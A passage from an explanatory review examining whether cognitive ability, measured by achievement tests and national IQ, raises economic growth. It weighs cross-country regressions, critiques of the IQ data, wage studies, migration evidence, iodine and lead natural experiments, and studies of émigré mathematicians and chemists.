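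Komatsu and Rappleye's second analysis avoids the delay between school and work by using PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills. Adult scores explained 4 percent or less of the differences in growth between countries. PIAAC covers mostly rich countries, which have little catching up to do and draw on the same technology, so Nelson and Phelps's model would predict a weak link there. The result is evidence against the view that a rich country can grow much faster by raising its scores.

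### Skill or persistence

Even if what the tests measure does cause growth, it may not all be cognitive ability. Students have little to gain from doing well on PISA, and some give up before the end. *Test Scores, Noncognitive Skills and Economic Growth* (Balart, Oosterveen and Webbink, 2015) separates cognitive ability from persistence.

PISA 2006 randomly gave each student one of 13 versions of the test booklet. Each booklet contained four blocks of questions, and each block appeared in all four positions across the booklets. Balart and colleagues could therefore compare how well students answered the same question early and late in the test, so any drop in performance could not come from harder questions at the end. For each country, they estimated the chance of a correct answer at the start and how much it fell by the end.

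Greek and Hungarian students started the PISA test about equally well, with a 78 or 79 percent chance of answering a question correctly. By the end, that chance had fallen to 70 percent for the Hungarians and 62 percent for the Greeks, and Hungary's overall score was 28 points higher. The drop over the test was less than 4 percentage points for Finnish students and 34 for Colombian students. These drops were stable from one round of PISA to the next, so they seem to reflect something lasting about a country's students.

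Balart and colleagues then put both measures into Hanushek and Woessmann's growth regression for the 37 countries with suitable data. When only the starting level is included, a one standard deviation increase in it goes with 2.1 percentage points more growth. Adding the drop reduces this by 40 percent, to about 1.3, and a one standard deviation smaller drop has an effect of about the same size. In the published version, Balart and colleagues (2018) also find similar effects for the two. When the 2015 regression controls for openness and property rights, only the drop remains statistically significant. With initial income in logarithms, the starting level looks much more important than the drop.

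The split between skill and persistence is uncertain because the two measures correlate at about 0.6, and 37 countries are too few to separate them cleanly. The drop is also an imperfect measure of persistence. Balart and colleagues counted questions that students never reached as wrong answers, and students may run out of time because they work slowly or because they lose interest. Still, the result casts doubt on attributing the full 2 points to cognitive skill.

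### Growth regressions with national IQ

In *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth* (2006), Garett Jones and Joel Schneider used different data, a collection of IQ tests from 81 countries compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Jones and Schneider ignored the figures for 104 other countries, which Lynn and Vanhanen had estimated partly by assuming that members of a racial group have the same average IQ wherever they live. They also dropped eleven of the 81 countries, mostly because the samples were too small or consisted of emigrants. Of the remaining 70, up to 51 had the necessary economic data.

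By then economists had proposed dozens of causes of growth, but many looked important only in regressions that included certain other variables. To guard against this, Jones and Schneider took 21 variables that had passed earlier checks, such as openness to trade and investment in equipment, and ran a regression for each of the 1,330 possible combinations of three. Every regression also controlled for income, primary school enrolment and life expectancy in 1960.

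In all 1,330 of Jones and Schneider's regressions, higher average IQ was associated with faster economic growth from 1960 to 1992, and the relation was statistically significant in all but three. Averaged across the regressions, with more weight on those that fit better, each additional IQ point was associated with 0.11 percentage points more growth a year, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.16. At that rate, a country averaging ten points higher would have grown about 1.1 percentage points faster a year. When OECD countries were excluded, the relation was significant in only about three fifths of the regressions, which Jones and Schneider attribute to the narrower range of countries left in the sample.

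All 1,330 regressions use the same IQ figures for largely the same countries, so they are closer to one test repeated with different controls than to 1,330 separate tests. They show that none of the 21 variables accounts for the link between IQ and growth, but they cannot show which way the causation runs. If a country's growth affected its IQ score, the two would still be correlated under most of the controls.

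Jones and Schneider consider a level effect more plausible than a permanent growth effect. In their regressions, a country closes about 2 percent of the gap to its long-run income each year. If one more IQ point adds 0.12 percentage points to growth, the unweighted average, it raises long-run income by 0.12 divided by 1.98, or 6.1 percent. The method based on individual wages gives only 1.5 to 4 percent, depending on the role of capital. The difference could be a benefit that able people bring to those around them, or the part of the correlation that ability did not cause.

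### Does ability work through adoption?

In *Cognitive Ability and Technology Diffusion*, Garett Jones tested whether populations with higher cognitive ability grow faster because they adopt foreign techniques sooner. He related growth in total factor productivity from 1960 to 1995 to national IQ, and also to IQ multiplied by the country's productivity in 1960. If ability works through adoption, it should matter most in countries that started with low productivity, because they have the most left to adopt, and the coefficient on the multiplied term should be negative. The coefficient was negative across 68 countries, and IQ predicted productivity growth far better than years of schooling did.

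This is weaker support for adoption than it seems. Less productive countries tend to catch up anyway, and the multiplied term also captures that tendency. A regression that includes IQ and starting productivity separately accounts for 68 percent of the variation in growth, compared with 70 percent for the adoption version. Jones reports that the multiplied term stays negative and significant when he adds starting productivity on its own. But by his estimates, an extra IQ point is associated with about 0.12 percentage points more annual growth at the bottom of the 1960 productivity range and still 0.08 at the top, where Nelson and Phelps would expect almost none. In the 25 countries with IQ scores from before 1970, IQ still predicts growth, but the multiplied term is no longer significant.

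Jones tests only catch-up growth. He treats the United States as the frontier and takes its productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year as given, so his results cannot show whether higher ability would make the frontier advance faster.

His model also implies that a country below some level of average IQ would adopt techniques too slowly to keep pace. He puts this threshold at 72 in one version and 81 in another. Nearly every sub-Saharan country in the dataset falls below 72. One of them, Botswana, was among Africa's great growth successes in the same period. The prediction rests on the African figures in Lynn and Vanhanen's collection, which are the ones critics dispute most.

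### How good are the IQ data?

Lynn and Vanhanen relied on a single study for 36 of the 81 countries. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues systematically reviewed the African evidence, with explicit rules for which studies to include. They put average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at about 82 by British norms, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's estimate of below 70. A difference of 12 points is as large as many of the gaps between countries that the regressions are meant to explain. Rebecca Sear, a demographer, argued in 2022 that national IQ datasets draw on small, unrepresentative samples and do not measure ability comparably across the world. In a 2020 statement, the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association called conclusions drawn from Lynn's data unsound and advised researchers not to use the data.

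Jones and Schneider anticipated some of this criticism. Where several studies exist for one country, their averages correlate at 0.94. Across 23 countries, national IQ accounts for 70 percent of the variation in mathematics achievement scores and 75 percent in science, but only 34 percent in reading. Random errors in the data would tend to make the estimated effect of IQ too small.

The last point holds only if the errors are random. If the tests understate ability where people are poor and have had little schooling, low recorded IQ will correlate with slow growth even if ability has no effect. Agreement between studies does not rule this out, because two studies can share the same bias. Achievement scores cannot settle the question either, because few of the poorest countries took part in the school tests.

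The adjustment for the Flynn effect adds a further error. Lynn and Vanhanen assumed that scores rise by two or three points a decade everywhere, so they raised a 1957 Iranian average from 80 to 84 to compare it with a 1979 British test. But Jones and Schneider cite a study in which Kenyan scores rose almost three times as fast between 1984 and 1998 as scores in industrialised countries typically did. A uniform adjustment will give the wrong figure for any country whose scores were rising that quickly.

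### Average IQ as a sign of modernisation

The Kenyan gains went along with more literate parents, smaller families and better nutrition. Some researchers, including Wicherts, therefore see a country's average IQ largely as a reflection of how far it has modernised. On this view, average scores rise as part of the same process that brings schooling, better health, smaller families and economic growth.

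In Garett Jones's data, average IQ measured before 1970 correlates at 0.58 with productivity in 1960 and at 0.77 with productivity in 1995. If wealth simply produced high scores, the first correlation should be the stronger one, so this is some evidence against that explanation. But only 25 countries have such early scores. The effect of early IQ on growth also loses statistical significance when Jones controls for the share of Confucians in the population, and again when he adds an indicator for sub-Saharan Africa. A few fast-growing East Asian countries may account for much of the effect.

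*Investigating the Relationship Between National Wealth and National IQ*, by Kreiter, Neipp and Wongupparaj (2026), is the most recent attempt to determine whether higher IQ makes countries richer or wealth raises IQ. They selected 86 countries with incomes below $2,000 per person in 1974 and followed them until 2023. They argue that differences in wealth cannot explain these countries' differences in IQ, because all of them started out poor. The correlation between average IQ and the rise in income was 0.43 after ten years and 0.74 after 49, and they concluded that IQ causes growth.

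However, the half of the countries with higher IQ was already 70 percent richer in 1974, averaging $749 per person compared with $437 in the other half. Kreiter and colleagues also measured growth in dollars, which favours countries that start richer. The high-IQ group gained about $9,800 per person and the low-IQ group less than $2,000, a ratio of five to one. Proportionally, the first group's income grew 14-fold and the second's about 5.5-fold, which is still a difference of about 2 percentage points a year.

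The larger problem is that the IQ figures come from a dataset that Lynn and David Becker published in 2019, not from 1974. A country that grew rapidly in the 1980s may therefore score higher partly because some of the people tested grew up in the resulting prosperity. Kreiter and colleagues reply that countries' IQ rankings have hardly changed in fifty years, but this is hard to verify for countries with few early tests. The dataset also estimates some countries' missing scores from those of their neighbours. Neighbouring countries often have similar economic fortunes, so these estimates may correlate with growth for reasons unrelated to ability. A better test would use scores collected from representative samples in the early 1970s, but few poor countries have them.

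### What a few dozen countries can settle

Country regressions show fairly convincingly that years of schooling are a poor measure of a workforce's skills, and that what people have learned predicts growth between 1960 and 2000 much better. The clearest evidence comes from achievement tests. The IQ results support the same conclusion but are based on worse data.

Comparisons between countries are much less informative about the size of the effect. One well-known exercise tested 67 possible causes of growth, and a regression on 50 countries cannot control for that many at once. The countries are also not independent. South Korea and Taiwan share much of their history, trade and culture, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated countries would, and running more regressions on the same countries would not change that.

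A comparison with wages suggests that the headline estimate is too high. In the version of Hanushek and Woessmann's regression that uses the logarithm of starting income, growth is 1.985 points higher for each standard deviation in scores and 0.879 points lower for each unit of log income. If the effect is on the level of income, the long-run gain is the first number divided by the second, or 2.26 log units, which would make a country more than nine times as rich. In the immigrant test, the same difference in scores raises earnings by 14 percent, or output by about 20 percent once capital has adjusted. Benefits to other people would have to be enormous to explain the gap. It seems more likely that part of the 2 points reflects institutions, reverse causality or other things that go with high scores. Hanushek and Woessmann point out that even half the estimated effect would be worth a great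 deal.

These data cannot separate a level effect from a growth effect, because the same regression implies that a country takes more than 60 years to cover half the distance to its long-run income, and the data span 40. Hanushek and Woessmann simulated a school reform that raises scores by a quarter of a standard deviation. Over 80 years, the reform adds 6.2 percent to the present value of GDP if it raises growth permanently and 4.3 percent if it raises growth temporarily.

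These regressions are limited as evidence about frontier growth because their method only explains why some countries grew faster than others. Any growth that all countries share from new technology goes into the constant term, the part of the equation that is the same for every country. If abler researchers in the United States or Japan doubled the world's rate of invention and every country benefited equally, the constant would rise and the coefficient on test scores would stay the same.

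## Evidence from individuals: earnings, migration, health and schooling

Workers in the same country share the same laws, banks, roads and courts, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. Economists have studied how people's test scores relate to their later wages for decades, and they usually find that one more IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher pay. At that rate, a person with an IQ of 115 earns about 16 percent more than a person with an IQ of 100.

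### What an IQ point earns

Garett Jones assumed in his growth model that each additional IQ point raises earnings by 1 percent. He gave most weight to American studies that put the gain between 0.7 and 1.4 percent. Estimates for six developing countries averaged about 0.8 percent, with Kenya at 1.07 and Ghana at 0.67. An earlier survey of 65 estimates of varying quality found an average of only 0.5 percent and no trend over four decades.

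Estimates of how much ability raises wages depend on the worker's age and on what the researcher holds constant. In a study of Wisconsin men who took an IQ test in high school, each additional point was associated with 0.7 percent higher wages at age 35 and 1.4 percent at 53, so studies of young workers may understate the return. Adjusting for schooling and other characteristics cut those figures to 0.3 and 0.7 percent. Without adjustment, the estimates include the effects of advantages such as richer parents. But the adjustment also removes any extra wages that abler pupils earn because their ability kept them in school longer, so the true figure probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

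Pay also depends on traits that an IQ test does not measure, and Sweden has unusually good data on them. From 1969 to 2000, nearly all Swedish men took a test of reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding when they were assessed for military service at 18 or 19. A psychologist then interviewed each man for 25 minutes and scored his maturity, energy, emotional stability and ability to work in a group. Economists call these traits non-cognitive skills. Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, found that men who were unemployed or earned very little tended to lack non-cognitive skills rather than cognitive ability. Cognitive ability was the stronger predictor of skilled workers' wages and of earnings above the median.

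Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018), in *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, matched the enlistment scores with the wages of men aged 38 to 42 between 1992 and 2013. Among men with equal interview scores, a one standard deviation higher cognitive score went with 11.4 percent higher wages, or about 0.8 percent per IQ point. Among men with equal cognitive scores, a one standard deviation higher interview score went with 9.8 percent higher wages. When the comparison was limited to men with the same education, these differences fell to 6.6 percent for the cognitive score and 7.9 percent for the interview score. The two scores, age and year together accounted for 41 percent of the variation in wages.

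A single IQ score may also miss some useful mental skills. *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which specific abilities, such as technical knowledge, were at least a third as important as general intelligence for income, education and career.

### Whether the return is falling

Edin and colleagues (2022) report that the return to cognitive skill in Sweden was fairly stable from 1992 to 2013, with a modest fall after 2000, while the return to non-cognitive skill roughly doubled. Within cognitive skill, Hermo, Pällysaho and colleagues, in *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, found that the return to logical reasoning in Sweden rose relative to the return to vocabulary.

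The fall in Finland was larger. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, used military tests of about 479,000 men and their earnings at ages 36 to 39. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on the cognitive test earned about 20 percent more in 2001 and about 14 percent more in 2015, or roughly 1.2 and 0.9 percent more per IQ point. The decline was steepest among low earners. Over the same years the return to extraversion tripled, mainly because sociable, energetic men became more likely to have a job. These are yearly earnings, which depend on how much people work as well as on their hourly pay.

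American evidence also points to a fall in the wage return to cognitive skill, but Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024) give a reason to doubt it in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*. They compared young people first surveyed in 1979 with young people first surveyed in 1997. Among white men, the wage gain from one more point on an adjusted military test (not an IQ point) fell from 0.68 to 0.46 percent. But more men in the younger group had very low scores, so fitting a single straight line gave more weight to wage differences at the bottom. When the researchers gave both groups the same spread of scores, the return for white men did not change between the groups. For white women, the original drop was not statistically significant, and the same correction made it larger.

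In *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.*, Lochner, Park and Shin (2025) used the pay histories of American workers instead of test scores. From these histories, drawn from surveys and tax records, they inferred the returns to skills that the data do not record. They estimate that these returns fell substantially in the late 1980s and 1990s, well before the Finnish decline. Pay gaps between workers with similar recorded characteristics still widened, because differences in their skills grew.

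The return to ability has probably fallen in some places, though the timing differs by country. This need not mean that ability contributes less to output, because the wage for a skill can fall when more people have it. The estimates are still close to 1 percent per point, and none is near the figure for countries.

### Why nations might gain more than their workers

Across countries, one additional IQ point is associated with about 6 percent more income, according to an Econlib post. In *National IQ and National Productivity*, Garett Jones (2011) cites a study in rural Pakistan in which workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an abstract pattern test earned 13 percent more. He concedes that an effect of this size is far too small to explain poverty in South Asia. For ability to explain that poverty, each person's ability must also benefit other people.

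Capital adjustment closes part of the gap without any such benefit, by turning the 1 percent wage gain into a 1.5 percent income gain. Jones proposes four channels to explain the remaining 4.5 of the 6 points.

**Saving.** People with higher IQs tend to be more patient. Jones cites a review of two dozen studies, nearly all of which found this, whether the test was a child waiting for a second marshmallow or an adult choosing between $1 tomorrow and $2 next week. A patient population saves more and so builds up more machines and buildings per worker. National IQ correlates at 0.64 with the ratio of capital to output.

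**Cooperation.** In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Jones collected dozens of experiments in which American students played the game repeatedly. Cooperation was 5 to 8 percent higher at universities where the average SAT score for admission was 100 points higher. In unpublished experiments by Jones and two colleagues, the pair's IQ mattered five times as much as the individual player's. Business partners and political parties often face the same temptation to cheat, and a country where they resist it can spend less on lawyers, guards and soldiers.

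In Kremer's O-ring theory of **fragile production**, one mistake can ruin a valuable product. The theory seems to imply that wages should rise steeply with skill within countries as well as between them, which conflicts with the wage evidence. To resolve this, Jones adds a second, "foolproof" sector, where mistakes do little damage. Skilled workers can work there too, but will do so only if it pays about as well as O-ring work. Less skilled workers in the same country do similar jobs for similar pay. A country with too few skilled workers to run an O-ring sector doesn't have this upward pressure on wages, so everyone in it is poor.

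**Policy.** Americans who do well on a vocabulary test are more likely to favour free markets and trade, and the test predicts these views better than education does. If such policies make a country richer, more able voters raise everybody's income. But the evidence is weakest in the very poorest countries, where it matters most to the argument. Skilled workers there support trade hardly more than other workers do, and may even support it less.

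### The case for confounding

The excess could instead come from a third factor, such as good institutions, and the laboratory results do not exclude this. They show that abler people behave differently in small groups, but not how much a country's income would rise if everyone in it gained a point. Even the cooperation result compares whole universities, which differ in wealth, selectivity and campus life as well as in admission scores.

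At the national level, the evidence for the channels has the same weakness as the original correlation. Reliable courts and banks give people good reason to save, so countries that have them would have more capital at any level of ability. People who trust that next year's payment will arrive will also look more patient in a survey. Jones finds that Asian countries with higher IQs rank higher on the World Bank's ease of doing business index, and takes this as support for the cooperation channel. But well-run countries could equally have higher IQs because they have better schools and clinics. Jones himself says that other forces help to shape institutions.

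Jones's reply to the charge of reverse causality is stronger. If wealth produced high scores, East Asian scores should have started low and risen as those economies boomed. But Jones cites four early samples, from Japan (1951 and 1967), Taiwan (1956) and Hong Kong (1968), that all averaged at least 100. Indonesia averaged 89 in 1959, and Malaysia averaged only 92 in 1992. The samples are few, but they make it hard to believe that income alone produced the East Asian scores. They do not rule out a third factor, such as a long tradition of schooling and orderly administration, which could have produced both the high early scores and the fast growth that followed.

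### What migrants take with them

Migration helps separate the effect of workers on income from the effect of the country they work in. A nurse who moves from Manila to Chicago keeps her skills, habits and health, but changes her equipment, employer, colleagues and government. Her pay rise, as a share of the income gap between the two countries, shows how much of the gap comes from the places rather than the workers.

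Hendricks and Schoellman (2018), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, made this comparison with the wages of the same people before and after they moved to the United States. Earlier studies saw only the American wage and had to guess how unusual the migrants were. In the 2017 working paper, Hendricks and Schoellman describe a survey of people who received permanent residence in 2003, of whom 2,006 reported usable wages from both countries. They converted the earlier wages to dollars, corrected for differences in prices, and got these results for the poorer countries:

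| Home country's output per worker, relative to the US | Migrants | Pay rose by a factor of | Gap in output per worker | Share of the gap that travels with the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/16 | 281 | 3.2 | 31.8 | 66% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 617 | 2.8 | 11.9 | 58% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 436 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 63% |

The shares use logarithms because the two causes multiply. In the first row, American workers produce 31.8 times as much as workers in the migrants' home countries. Moving to the United States multiplies a migrant's pay by 3.2, so human capital accounts for the remaining factor of about ten. Across the three groups, human capital accounts for 62 percent of the gap. If skilled and unskilled workers are treated as doing different jobs, the best estimate is about 60 percent, with a range from one half to two thirds.

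Two features of the sample make this figure uncertain. Many migrants took a worse job in America than the one they had left, perhaps because employers did not recognise their qualifications. Their American wages then understate their skills, and correcting for this lowers the human capital share to about half. The sample also contains few people with little schooling, and migrants who never went to high school gained 82 percent more from moving than college graduates from the same country. In a second set of surveys, which covers Mexico and other Latin American countries and includes many less educated and undocumented migrants, the human capital share was 38 percent. Among the poorer countries other than Mexico, it was 80 percent.

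Human capital here means everything that travels with the worker, including schooling, experience, health and work habits. Cognitive ability seems to be a modest part of it. Jones and Schneider calculated that the direct effect of national IQ on workers' productivity explains about one sixth of global inequality in log income, far less than the 60 percent explained by human capital as a whole.

The migration results also limit how much Jones's channels can explain. A migrant leaves behind her home country's capital, politics, habits of cooperation and most of her colleagues, so all four channels belong to the 40 percent of the income gap that is due to countries rather than workers. If the income differences associated with IQ divide in the same proportions as income differences in general, spillovers could account for at most 2.4 of the 6 percent per IQ point, even if they explained all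 the differences in technology and institutions. The wage effect accounts for another 1.5 percent. The remaining 2 percent or so would have to come from confounders that workers carry with them, such as schooling and health. This calculation is rough, and the Mexican figures or a broader definition of capital would change it, but it suggests that spillovers cannot be the whole explanation.

### Iodine

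The wage studies discussed so far all compare people who already differ in ability and usually differ in other ways too. Natural experiments that raise ability avoid this problem.

Iodised salt is the best known of them. A pregnant woman who gets too little iodine cannot make enough thyroid hormone, which the child's brain needs to develop. American soils differ greatly in iodine, so before 1924 the risk depended largely on where people lived. That year the Morton Salt Company began to sell iodised salt nationwide, and it soon became common everywhere. Children born just afterwards in iodine-poor places therefore had an advantage over their older neighbours, while those in iodine-rich places gained little.

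Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used medical data from the First World War draft to identify places that lacked iodine, and records of Second World War recruits to estimate the effect of iodised salt on IQ. The records lacked test scores, but the army sent higher-scoring recruits to the Air Forces more often, so Feyrer and colleagues inferred scores from where men served. They estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about one standard deviation, or 15 points, in the most deficient quarter of the population. This indirect measure leaves room for error, but a review of research in poor countries, cited by Jones, estimates that iodine deficiency lowers IQ by a similar 13.5 points. A gain of 15 points for a quarter of the population raises the national average by almost 4 points, about as much as the Flynn effect did in roughly a decade.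 The salt also caused a sharp rise in deaths from thyroid disease, mostly among older people in deficient areas.

Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2020) studied how the same change affected earnings. They compared people whose mothers had access to iodised salt during pregnancy with people born slightly earlier, and tested whether the difference was larger in states that had lacked iodine. Income rose by 11 percent, labour force participation by 0.68 percentage points and full-time work by 0.9 percentage points. Young women accounted for most of these gains, though later in life both men and women had higher family incomes.

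The two studies don't give a reliable return per point, even though dividing 11 percent by 15 points gives 0.7 percent, close to the wage studies. Feyrer and colleagues' 15-point figure is for the worst-affected quarter of Americans and is based on male recruits, whereas the 11 percent income gain is an average across whole states and came mostly from women. Iodine also affects energy and general health, so some of the extra income may have nothing to do with test scores. The two studies do establish the direction of cause, because the salt reached people regardless of their income and the children it helped later earned more.

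### Lead

Lead damages the developing brain, and for decades most children breathed it in from car exhaust. Its effect is hard to measure because poor families tend to live near busy roads. Jones cites a study in the Philippines in which each additional unit of lead in the blood was associated with 2.5 to 3.3 fewer IQ points. The average child had about seven units, so he estimates that lead could be lowering the children's IQs by 15 points each. This assumes that lead caused the entire difference and that the damage is proportional to the amount of lead in the blood, down to zero.

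Hans Grönqvist, Peter Nilsson and Per-Olof Robling used a better design in their 2020 study of Sweden's move away from leaded petrol. They followed about 800,000 children into adulthood and measured how far pollution had fallen in each area using samples of moss, which absorbs lead from the air. Because pollution fell over time, children born a few years apart in the same place had different exposure. Even low exposure did lasting harm, especially to boys. In 2012 the US authorities halved the level of blood lead that doctors treat as high. A fall in a child's blood lead from the old threshold to the new one corresponds to a gain of about 4 percent in adult earnings.

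This is good evidence that cleaner air raises earnings, but weaker evidence that cognitive ability does. Much of the benefit for schooling and crime came through non-cognitive skills such as self-control. The Swedish enlistment data show why it would be a mistake to read the 4 percent as a return to IQ.

### Schooling

People with more schooling tend to have higher IQs, but abler children also choose to stay in school longer. Changes in the law help separate the effect of schooling from the effect of this choice. Between 1955 and 1972, Norwegian municipalities raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, some much earlier than others. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway (2012) compared men schooled under the old rule with men schooled under the new one, using their scores on a military test taken at about age 19. Each extra year of school raised IQ by about 3.7 points.

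That figure is towards the upper end of what other studies find. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Some of the studies adjusted for an earlier IQ score, some used reforms like Norway's, and others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The gain was 1 to 5 IQ points per year of schooling, depending on the method. An older review that Jones cites found a gain of 1 to 4 points.

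Neither the Norwegian study nor the 2018 review measured income. A year of schooling raises pay, and if each IQ point adds 1 percent, a gain of 3.7 points could account for a good part of the rise. But school also teaches bookkeeping and foreign languages, and gives people certificates that employers look for, so the pay rise doesn't measure the effect of IQ alone.

It is also unclear how general the gain is. Students who practise one part of an IQ test get better at that part without improving on the others, which psychologists call a hollow gain. Jones thought it an open question whether gains from schooling are hollow. Teaching children to handle abstract puzzles might raise their scores without making them better at solving problems at work. The evidence from iodine is more convincing in this respect, because iodised salt does not give children practice at tests.

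### From people to economies

Together, the experiments make it very likely that higher ability makes individuals more productive, but they are consistent with almost any effect on national growth. Each measures the difference between a group that gained ability and another group in the same economy that did not, so it misses any effect that the two groups share.

This can overstate the national effect. If a woman from an iodine-poor state gets an office job that would otherwise have gone to a woman from an iodine-rich one, the comparison counts both the first woman's gain and the second's loss as a benefit of iodine, even though output has barely changed. The pay premium for ability may also shrink when a whole generation becomes more able, and a study would miss this if it looked at a single group whose ability rose within a large labour market.

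It can also make the effect look too small, because Jones's spillovers, such as better laws, would help the comparison group too.

The growth forecast depends heavily on whether it uses the private or the national return to IQ. Iodised salt raised average American IQ by almost 4 points over about forty years, as the generations born after 1924 replaced older workers. Growth during those decades would have been about 0.14 percentage points a year faster if each IQ point raised income by 1.5 percent (the private return), and more than half a percentage point faster if each raised it by 6 percent (the national return). In either case, the extra growth would have ended once the last of the older workers had retired. The 11 percent gain in income that Adhvaryu and colleagues measured is compatible with both returns.

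Inventions are the extreme case, as in growth regressions. If a child helped by iodine had grown up to design a better engine, factories in every state would have used it, so the comparison between states would not have captured the engine's benefit.

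## Evidence from changes in the supply of researchers

New ideas cross borders, but the papers and patents that record them list dates, authors and fields. Economists can therefore compare fields instead of places when many able researchers suddenly enter some fields and not others. This happened in the United States when Soviet mathematicians arrived in the early 1990s and when chemists fleeing the Nazis arrived after 1933.

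### Soviet mathematicians

For decades Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from Western ones. Censors opened their foreign mail, and from 1936 they published almost exclusively in Soviet journals. As a result, the two groups specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those who came to the United States averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for Americans already active.

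Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how closely the work of each of 29,392 American mathematicians matched the Soviet mix of fields before 1990, then compared each person's output before and after 1992. On their main scale, 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect match. The annual output of a mathematician at 1 fell by 0.13 papers relative to that of a mathematician at 0. Over 17 years, that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published.

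Few Americans were close to a perfect match, so the overall loss was much smaller. Borjas and Doran expected the established Americans, based on their earlier careers, to publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans published 8,875, about 6 percent fewer, and the émigrés added 371. The combined total was statistically indistinguishable from the number expected without any émigrés.

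The newcomers brought new knowledge. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, despite asking everyone in America who might help, until a Soviet visitor introduced him to a body of work he had not known. But the Americans whose fields overlapped most with the Soviet ones wrote 15 to 20 percent fewer highly cited papers after 1992. Those who coauthored papers with an émigré avoided this decline but did not produce more highly cited papers than before.

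One reason was that few jobs were added. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help the Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused. Many of the Americans who lost out were young mathematicians who moved to less productive universities or stopped publishing.

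Citations are a better measure of whether mathematics advanced than the number of papers, which will barely change if journals have a fixed number of pages, however good the newcomers are. The émigrés' citations more than replaced those the Americans lost, but the net gain was not statistically significant. Borjas and Doran see a plausible though weak case that the country got "a somewhat larger number of slightly more interesting theorems".

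### Émigré chemists

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares 60 classes of technology in which these émigrés held US patents with 106 in which only other German or Austrian chemists did.

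| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | 1920–32 | 1933–70 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 |
| 106 comparison classes | 218 | 249 |

The figures exclude the émigrés' own patents. After adjusting for other influences, such as the age of each technology, Moser and colleagues estimate that the émigrés' arrival added 75 patents per class per year, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes.

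The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues based their estimate on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to choose their research for its prospects in America. This raised the estimated increase to 71 percent. One possible reason is that anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

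The growth came from newcomers, while established researchers, as in mathematics, did not become more productive. Each émigré class attracted about 58 more new inventors a year, and three quarters of them had never patented before in any of the 166 classes.

The 31 percent may still be too high. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to 4,500 a year, though some patents may count in more than one class. That is a lot to attribute to 26 professors who took out only 157 US patents themselves in fifty years. Moser and colleagues think the professors were the visible part of a larger movement, and they identify 34 younger chemists who also came to the United States and patented mostly in the same classes. But some of the growth may have been unrelated to the émigrés. Allowing for each class's earlier trend leaves the estimates about the same size but makes them much less precise.

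### Why the two results differ

Moser and colleagues point out that the Patent Office can grant a patent to every invention that qualifies, whereas journals have limited space and universities have limited posts. An extra chemist can therefore patent inventions without preventing others from patenting theirs.

The two studies also count different people. Borjas and Doran's totals cover the émigrés and the Americans who had published before 1990. They leave out anyone who entered mathematics later, whereas later entrants produced most of the gain in chemistry. In a separate comparison of doctoral students, Borjas and Doran found that students of émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only about 3 percent of students had an émigré adviser. Students of Americans who worked in Soviet-style fields did worse, and the average across all students seems to have fallen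 slightly. This comparison measures students' productivity but doesn't show whether the émigrés attracted more people into mathematics.

The effect also depends on how much time has passed. In chemistry it peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, two or three decades after the dismissals, whereas the mathematics data end 16 years after the influx. A sudden increase in able researchers may therefore do little at first except increase competition for posts, but it can raise output later if industry or universities create jobs for the people the newcomers train.

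### Olympiad contestants

Both episodes changed the number and quality of researchers at the same time. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, looked at quality alone by following 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. In this annual competition for school students, contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

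Among contestants from the same country and year, each additional point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. A contestant who scored one standard deviation higher than another was about 11 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate, which 22 percent of all contestants did. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

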